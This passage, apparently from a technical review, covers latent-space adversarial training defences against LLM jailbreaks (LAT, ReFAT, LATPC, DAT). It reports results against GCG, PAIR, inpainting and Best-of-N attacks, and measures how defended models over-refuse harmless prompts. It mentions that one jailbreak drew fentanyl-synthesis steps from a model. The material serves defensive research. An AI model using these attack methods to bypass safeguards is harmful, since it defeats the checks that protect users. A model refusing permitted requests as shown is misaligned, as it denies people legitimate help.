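The adversary therefore cannot reach the harmless prompt, and training can turn the read-out toward the direction that separates the two prompts. One solution is w = (5.51, −0.69) with b = −0.89. The table compares the refusal probabilities under the two repairs.

| Prompt | Original model | Constant added | New read-out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful, no perturbation | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
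| Harmful, worst perturbation | 0.59 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Harmless but similar | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| Everyday | 0.02 | 0.05 | Below 0.01 |

The new read-out resists the attack as well as the constant does, without changing the refusal probability on the similar harmless prompt. Whether training finds it depends on the benign data. If the benign set contains only everyday prompts, adding the constant raises the benign loss, −log(1 − P(refuse)), from 0.02 to 0.05, which is only a weak penalty. If the set includes the similar prompt, the constant raises the loss on that prompt from 0.60 to 1.25, which pushes training strongly toward the new read-out. UltraChat consists mostly of everyday prompts.

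A larger ε can reduce utility before the conflict becomes unavoidable, because the good solution becomes harder to learn. The new read-out has a length of 5.55, more than twice the original, because its output has to change over the short distance between the edge of the adversary's range and the harmless prompt. With ε = 0.75, that distance shrinks to 0.06 and the read-out would need a length of about 30. Training may not reach that length in a few hundred steps, and if it did, the model's output would change sharply with tiny differences between prompts.

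How far this applies to a real model depends on how the distances between harmful and harmless activations compare with ε, which none of these papers reports. "How do I kill a process?" and "How do I kill a person?" share most of their tokens, so their activations could be close in early layers and further apart in later ones, where the activations reflect more of the meaning. A developer can get a rough estimate by running such pairs through the model and comparing the distance between their activations with ε at each perturbed layer and token position. The estimate is rough because the adversary acts on several layers at once, and a perturbation at one layer can grow by the next.

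The example explains over-refusal better than it explains the losses on GSM8K or IFEval. Those losses may come from changes to weights that both refusal and other abilities depend on, or from the model refusing more often, and the published scores don't separate the two causes.

### A minimum set of tests

Five kinds of test would have detected all of these losses. The original model also needs to be scored on each test under the same conditions, because Llama 2's acceptance of harmless requests differed by nearly 20 points between papers even before any LAT.

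| What to test | Suitable benchmark | How to run it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Knowledge | MMLU | Keep the chat template on and let the model write its answer, so that refusals lower the score |
| Multi-step reasoning | GSM8K | Sort a sample of wrong answers into refusals, formatting problems and real mistakes |
| Conversation | MT-Bench, with IFEval if possible | Report the two turns of MT-Bench separately |
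| Ordinary compliance | A few hundred plain requests, some of them phrased as commands | Use a judge that recognises indirect refusals and unintelligible answers |
| Harmless prompts that look harmful | OR-Bench-Hard, or XSTest for a quick check | Judge the result by the increase over the original model |

The number of prompts matters most for the last two rows. With 40 prompts, a measured refusal rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 15 points, so the test could miss the 13-point increase that LPA caused on Qwen3-8B. The margin falls to about 3 points with 1,000 prompts.

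The tests should use the system prompt that the deployed model will have. The compliance tests are worth repeating with a minimal system prompt to see how much the wording matters. All five tests also have to use the same checkpoint as the jailbreak tests. Otherwise, a developer could report the robustness of a late checkpoint and the utility of an early one, and no single model would have both.

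## Reducing the loss of utility

An adjustment to LAT can raise utility by weakening the training, so that the model refuses fewer harmless requests but also resists fewer attacks. An adjustment is more valuable if it raises utility without reducing robustness. Telling these cases apart requires measuring both utility and robustness for each adjustment.

### Benign answers or the original model's probabilities

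The KL version of the benign loss has no effect until the defence loss changes the model, because the model starts as an exact copy of the original and the KL penalty and its gradient are both zero. The SFT version has a gradient from the start, because no model predicts the dataset's answers perfectly. If those answers are worse than the model's own, SFT makes the model worse even where adversarial training has done no damage.

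The KL penalty is also small when the model's behavior changes only slightly. Suppose the original model has a 90% chance of beginning a helpful answer to a harmless prompt and a 10% chance of refusing. The penalty is only 0.04 if training raises the chance of refusal to 20%, but 1.76 if training raises it to 90%.

Sheshadri and colleagues preferred the KL penalty for more capable models. The explanation for this preference is convincing, but they did not test it by publishing a comparison of both losses on the same model. Llama 3's MT-Bench score fell less with the KL penalty than Llama 2's did with SFT, but its MMLU score fell more.

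Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, made the same switch in CAT, the embedding-space method, and removed its loss thresholds. They report that preliminary runs with these changes had a better trade-off between utility and robustness. Llama 3 8B still answered only 46.4% of XSTest prompts after training, down from 66.0%, though its MMLU accuracy barely changed.

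The KL penalty probably failed to prevent this over-refusal because Hu and colleagues applied it to UltraChat, which contains few harmless requests that sound harmful. One defended model in their comparison, trained with circuit breaking, kept its XSTest score, at 67.2%, but they note that its training data included XSTest itself. That score doesn't measure how the model would handle new prompts, though it suggests that a developer could prevent much of the loss by adding prompts like those in XSTest to the benign data. The developer would then have to test the model on a different set, such as OR-Bench.

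SFT might be a better choice than a KL penalty for these added prompts, because the penalty preserves the original model's faults as well as its abilities. Qwen3-8B refused 53% of OR-Bench-Hard before LAT, and a KL penalty on similar prompts would tend to keep it near that rate. SFT on good answers to those prompts could lower the rate further, provided someone has checked that the prompts are harmless.

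### Stopping earlier

Merzouk and colleagues stopped LAT at the most robust checkpoint with no statistically significant change in utility. This preserved Qwen3-8B's benchmark scores, but the model was less robust than the LAT models in the original paper and still refused nearly every sensitive question.

In one example, a jailbreak got this model to write steps for synthesising fentanyl. Stopping training at a different point might have made the model more robust or less likely to refuse harmless requests, but probably not both.

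A stopping rule should include an over-refusal test, and every test it uses should be precise. With 100 GSM8K problems and an accuracy of 75%, the standard error is 4.3 points, so a loss of 8 points could pass as statistically insignificant. A developer with a noisier test would train for longer and lose more utility without noticing. It is safer to set the largest acceptable loss in advance and use enough problems to detect it.

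### Whitening the perturbation

Whitening, the rescaling that Sheshadri and colleagues tried for unlearning, restricts the adversary to smaller changes in directions where activations hardly vary on real text. If the activations have a standard deviation of 4 along one direction and 0.5 along another, a bound of 1 after rescaling lets the adversary move them by up to 4 along the first and 0.5 along the second. The perturbed activations should then look more like ordinary ones, and learning to resist them might do less harm to the model's usefulness.

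The main directions came from running Llama 2 7B on the original Harry Potter text and on the version with generic names and details. This second experiment also used low-rank adapters for all the methods, but whitening affected only LAT.

| Method | MMLU, main experiment (%) | MMLU, second experiment (%) | Familiarity with an excerpt in the prompt, main experiment | Familiarity with an excerpt in the prompt, second experiment |
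| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WHP | 46.3 | 43.7 | 0.037 | 0.062 |
| Contrastive WHP | 45.6 | 43.2 | 0.032 | 0.095 |
| Contrastive WHP with LAT | 43.9 | 44.0 | 0.028 | 0.083 |

In the main experiment, adding LAT lowered MMLU accuracy by 1.7 points. In the second, the LAT model scored 0.8 points higher than the model without LAT, so the researchers describe the trade-off as better. But the LAT model came out ahead because the other methods got worse. Whitening can't have caused that decline, and the adapters are a more likely cause.

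If the adapters also lowered the LAT model's accuracy, whitening may have offset the loss. A run with adapters and a plain bound would show whether this happened. The LAT model in the second experiment also showed about three times as much knowledge of the books when the prompt contained an excerpt.

### Perturbing only the refusal direction

A stricter limit is to let the adversary change only the direction that chat models mainly use for refusal. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, call their version ReFAT. For each batch, they compute the refusal direction r̂ again from samples of harmful and harmless instructions, using the same difference between average activations as Abbas and colleagues. They then change the activation h of every harmful prompt in the batch to

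$$h' = h - \hat{r}\hat{r}^{\top}h + \bar{r}$$

where r̄ is the average part of the harmless activations that lies along r̂. In the earlier example with r̂ = (0.6, 0.8), the activation (3, 1) had a component of 2.6 along r̂. If harmless prompts average 0.5 along this direction, the new activation is (1.74, −0.68).

The model therefore has to refuse a prompt that looks harmless along its main refusal direction. Since the program keeps recomputing r̂, moving refusal to a different single direction wouldn't help for long. ReFAT also needs no PGD search, so it takes considerably less compute than LAT.

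In early tests, Yu and colleagues set the component along r̂ to zero instead of the harmless average, and performance fell significantly. They suspect zero was outside its normal range. This gives some support to the idea behind whitening, that unnatural perturbations reduce utility more.

ReFAT's restriction makes sense only if real jailbreaks also work by changing activations along the refusal direction. Yu and colleagues tested this on three models with 400 HarmBench requests and four kinds of attack: GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN and jailbreaks written by people. On average, successful attacks moved the activations away from the refusal direction at all but the earliest layers. When the researchers reset the component along r̂ to its usual value for harmful prompts, the attacks stopped working.

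The second result is weaker evidence than the alignment between the attacks and the refusal direction. Increasing this component can make a model refuse a prompt even without an attack, so the reset might have stopped attacks that worked in some other way. The alignment result describes average shifts, however, and individual attacks may differ.

Yu and colleagues report that ReFAT made all three models significantly more robust while preserving general abilities such as question answering. However, ordinary question answering is a poor test of over-refusal, which ReFAT could plausibly cause. Because ReFAT removes the main sign of harm, the model has to rely on less obvious signs, such as alarming words, which harmless prompts may also contain.

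Yi, Li and colleagues (2025) restrict the perturbation further in *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models*. They object that ReFAT treats all the numbers in the refusal vector as equally important. Their method, LATPC, pairs harmful queries with harmless ones and computes the variance of each number's difference across the pairs. It then perturbs only the numbers with the lowest variance, because these differ most consistently between harmful and harmless queries.

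Low variance alone is a questionable criterion, because it would rank a number that always differs by 0.01 ahead of one that differs by about 2 with some variation, even though removing the first difference would barely affect the model. Dividing the average difference by its standard deviation would avoid favouring numbers that hardly change.

### Training fewer parameters

Another way to protect ordinary behaviour is to leave most of the model alone. He and colleagues froze the original weights and trained a small correction that acts on the activations at one layer:

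$$\Phi(h) = h + R^{\top}(Wh + b - Rh)$$

The rows of R are a few directions at right angles to each other, and Rh gives the activation's components along them. The correction replaces these components with the learned values Wh + b and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. For Llama 3.1 8B, the trained part has about 530,000 parameters, roughly as many as a rank-64 LoRA correction to one 4,096-by-4,096 matrix.

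The full method also runs the PGD search on a pruned copy of the model. The table shows the models' accuracy in classifying unaltered film reviews as positive or negative, and the attack success rate of GCG.

| Model | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy, full LAT (%) | Accuracy, small correction (%) | GCG success, full LAT (%) | GCG success, small correction (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
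| Llama 3.1 8B | 98 | 95 | 98 | 2 | 15 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 100 | 95 | 98 | 10 | 26 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 97 | 96 | 94 | 14 | 33 |

The smaller correction preserved accuracy better on only two of the three models, and GCG succeeded more often on all three. Random suffixes also succeeded against Qwen 38% of the time, compared with 6% under full LAT.

On Pythia, He and colleagues also tested the correction with PGD running on the full model, and GCG succeeded 26% of the time. The smaller correction therefore seems to account for about 12 of the 19 points by which GCG's success rate rose, and the pruned copy for about 7. Pruning half the neurons instead of a quarter raised the success rate to 89%, so there is little room to save more by pruning more.

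The position of the correction also mattered. On Pythia, GCG succeeded 61% of the time when the correction covered only the last token, compared with 26% when it covered the last 20 tokens. Accuracy was the same in both cases, so covering 20 tokens improved the trade-off between robustness and accuracy. Robustness was much worse when the correction was in a late layer.

The gains in accuracy are small, and sorting film reviews is a much narrower task than answering questions. A chat model could lose more, because the correction would apply to every answer.

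### Correcting the activations afterwards

Yi and colleagues reduce over-refusal after training, while the model is running. They train a linear classifier at each layer to separate ordinary harmless queries from harmless queries that sound harmful. For an activation h, it computes a score z = w·h + b, which the sigmoid function turns into a probability P. If P is above a threshold P₀ close to zero, the program moves the activation toward the harmless side:

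$$h' = h + \frac{\text{logit}(P_0) - z}{\|w\|}\cdot\frac{w}{\|w\|}$$

Here logit is the inverse of the sigmoid function. This is the smallest change that brings the probability down to P₀. With P₀ = 0.01, the target score is −4.6, so if w has length 2, a query with a score of 1 moves by 2.8.

Yi and colleagues compared LATPC with eight other defences on five kinds of jailbreak that disguise a harmful request. They report that it gave a better balance between safety and utility and reduced refusals of harmless queries that sound harmful, with negligible extra computation. The correction does not change the trained weights, so a developer can adjust P₀ without retraining.

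The correction is described as applying only to harmless queries, but the formula applies it whenever P exceeds P₀, and a truly harmful query would probably meet that condition too. A harmful query with a score of 3 would move by 3.8, further than the harmless one, and end at the same score of −4.6. The classifier's direction would then no longer separate the two queries at that layer.

The earlier training may limit the damage, since it taught the model to refuse when part of the refusal signal is missing. Jailbreak tests can check whether it limits the damage enough, but they need to run with the correction switched on, because that is the version of the model people will use.

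### Widening the range of training prompts

The adjustments described so far are mostly meant to make the same training less harmful to utility. Another approach is to improve robustness first, then trade some of that gain for utility, for example by giving the benign loss more weight.

*MixAT* (2025) combines text attacks with continuous perturbations, on the grounds that either kind alone leaves some attacks uncovered. Hu and colleagues argue that a gap remains. Adversarial training can fail because the adversary doesn't find the worst perturbation around a training prompt, or because the training prompts don't represent what people might write. A model may resist an elaborate suffix but still answer the same request when it is rewritten in the past tense or another language. Those rewordings are ordinary text, far from the small neighbourhood that δ covers around the original prompt.

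Distributional adversarial training (DAT) uses a diffusion language model to find more such prompts. A diffusion model can fill in missing text anywhere, whereas many language models only write from left to right. The researchers give it the opening of a harmful answer and have it fill in prompts that could have led to it, a technique called inpainting. They generated 1,000 prompts for each harmful behaviour in the HarmBench training set and kept the 16 for each behaviour that worked best on the target model, for a total of 1,600. They then ran CAT on these prompts, with a KL penalty on UltraChat.

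The table shows attack success rates on 100 behaviours from another benchmark, followed by XSTest compliance and MMLU accuracy, all in percent. "Any attack" is the percentage of behaviours for which at least one attack worked.

| Model | Training | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Inpainting | Any attack | XSTest | MMLU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B | None | 39 | 30 | 99 | 98 | 100 | 66.0 | 63.8 |
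| | CAT | 4 | 13 | 0 | 88 | 88 | 46.4 | 63.7 |
| | LAT | 9 | 15 | 0 | 94 | 94 | 44.4 | 61.9 |
| | MixAT | 4 | 3 | 2 | 77 | 77 | 45.6 | 61.2 |
| | DAT without perturbations | 20 | 13 | 88 | 23 | 88 | 53.6 | 64.4 |
| | DAT | 8 | 8 | 0 | 32 | 36 | 46.4 | 63.9 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | None | 92 | 45 | 98 | 99 | 100 | 74.8 | 78.9 |
| | CAT | 9 | 14 | 11 | 92 | 93 | 54.4 | 78.7 |
| | MixAT | 5 | 2 | 0 | 75 | 75 | 38.8 | 77.8 |
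| | DAT | 5 | 0 | 2 | 14 | 18 | 46.4 | 77.3 |

Both models resisted PAIR much better when trained with MixAT than with CAT. On Llama 3, MixAT scored 2.5 points lower than CAT on MMLU and only slightly lower on XSTest. On Qwen, XSTest compliance was nearly 16 points lower than with CAT, so part of the extra robustness may have come from refusing more often.

DAT's advantage is almost entirely against inpainting, the technique that generated its training prompts. The harmful behaviours in the test came from a different benchmark, but DAT had trained on the same kind of attack. Against GCG, PAIR and Best-of-N, it was roughly as robust as the other methods. The main tests also leave out past-tense rewording and translation, the two failures that motivated the work. The results show that earlier methods, including LAT, are seriously vulnerable to fluent prompts like those inpainting produces,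 but not that DAT handles rewordings in general.

XSTest compliance fell by 12 points when Hu and colleagues trained the model on the new prompts alone, and by another 7 when they added perturbations. Much of the over-refusal therefore came from training the model to refuse, and weaker perturbations wouldn't remove that part. The perturbations were still worth adding because they cut the success rate of Best-of-N attacks from 88% to zero.

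Hu and colleagues also support DAT with a theorem. It says that the true risk under attack, R_pop, and the risk on generated prompts, R_diff, satisfy

$$|R_{\text{pop}} - R_{\text{diff}}| \le 2M\varepsilon$$

where M is the largest possible size of the loss and ε (here not the perturbation bound) measures how far the generated prompts differ in distribution from real ones. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. Two distributions over whole prompts could easily be close to 1 apart, and the bound would then be about 2M. Two averages of a loss between −M and M can never differ by more than that anyway, so the theorem offers little reassurance unless the diffusion model is very good.

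The experiments that varied the prompts are more persuasive. Increasing the number of distinct prompts per behaviour from 1 to 16 lowered the success rate of inpainting attacks on Llama 3 from 54% to 22%, while XSTest compliance stayed around 40%. This is close to a controlled test of how much adding harmful data helps, although it used embedding perturbations. The quality of the prompts mattered even more than their number. At equal XSTest compliance, inpainting attacks succeeded 61% of the time against a model trained on the 16 least effective prompts per behaviour, and 22% of the time against one trained on the 16 most effective. With a single effective prompt per behaviour, they succeeded 54% of the time.

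Hu and colleagues measured the trade-off by varying the weight of the KL penalty and the number of steps in the inner attack, then plotting resistance to inpainting against XSTest compliance. DAT resisted inpainting better than CAT and MixAT at every level of compliance. With compliance close to that of the original Llama 3, it was still as robust as the earlier methods, but those methods gave little protection. At the settings in the table, CAT resisted only 12% of inpainting attacks and MixAT 23%. A developer can recover most of the lost compliance by adjusting the KL weight, but doing so loses most of the protection against inpainting.

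### Choosing a checkpoint

Before training, a developer can set a utility floor, which is the largest acceptable loss on each test. For a general assistant, this might be a 3-point drop on GSM8K and a 10-point rise in refusals on OR-Bench-Hard. A checkpoint has to stay within the limit on every test, because the average can be good even when the loss on one test is severe.

The next step is to sweep the settings. With a weight λ on the benign loss, the model minimises

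$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{defence}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{benign}}$$

The bound ε and the weight λ should be tuned together, because a stronger adversary raises the defence loss and so reduces the relative influence of the benign loss. Testing four values of ε with three of λ takes 12 runs. Trying two other sets of layers on the best two settings brings the total to 16, whereas a full grid with three sets of layers would take 36. In Merzouk and colleagues' variant of LAT, robustness improved only slowly beyond ε = 1, so it makes sense to include values around 1 as well as the more common 6.

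Saving a checkpoint every 10 or 20 steps makes early stopping part of the same search. The utility tests can run first, and only checkpoints that pass need the slower jailbreak tests. With the floor above, the choice might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Checkpoint | Loss on GSM8K (points) | Rise in over-refusal (points) | Requests broken by any attack (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
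| ε = 1, λ = 1, step 60 | 1 | 6 | 18 |
| ε = 1, λ = 1, step 120 | 2 | 14 | 9 |
| ε = 3, λ = 2, step 100 | 3 | 9 | 11 |
| ε = 6, λ = 1, step 100 | 9 | 38 | 3 |

The third checkpoint is the best choice. The second and fourth are more robust, but both refuse too many harmless requests.

Picking the best of many checkpoints makes its measured results look better than its true performance. Suppose 60 checkpoints all have a true attack success rate of 5%, and each is tested on 100 harmful requests. If their results are independent, there is a 90% chance that at least one will show a rate of 1% or less. The chosen checkpoint therefore needs a final test on new prompts, both harmful and harmless. Repeating the training with two or three other random seeds would show whether the settings work reliably or the first run was lucky.

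Comparing two methods fairly requires the same sweep and the same floor for both. On Qwen2.5 14B, for example, DAT resisted inpainting far better than CAT, but its XSTest compliance was 8 points lower. A fair comparison would require raising DAT's KL weight until its compliance matched CAT's 54.4%, then attacking both models again. On Llama 3, the two methods happen to have the same XSTest compliance, so the difference in inpainting success, 32% compared with 88%, is more informative.
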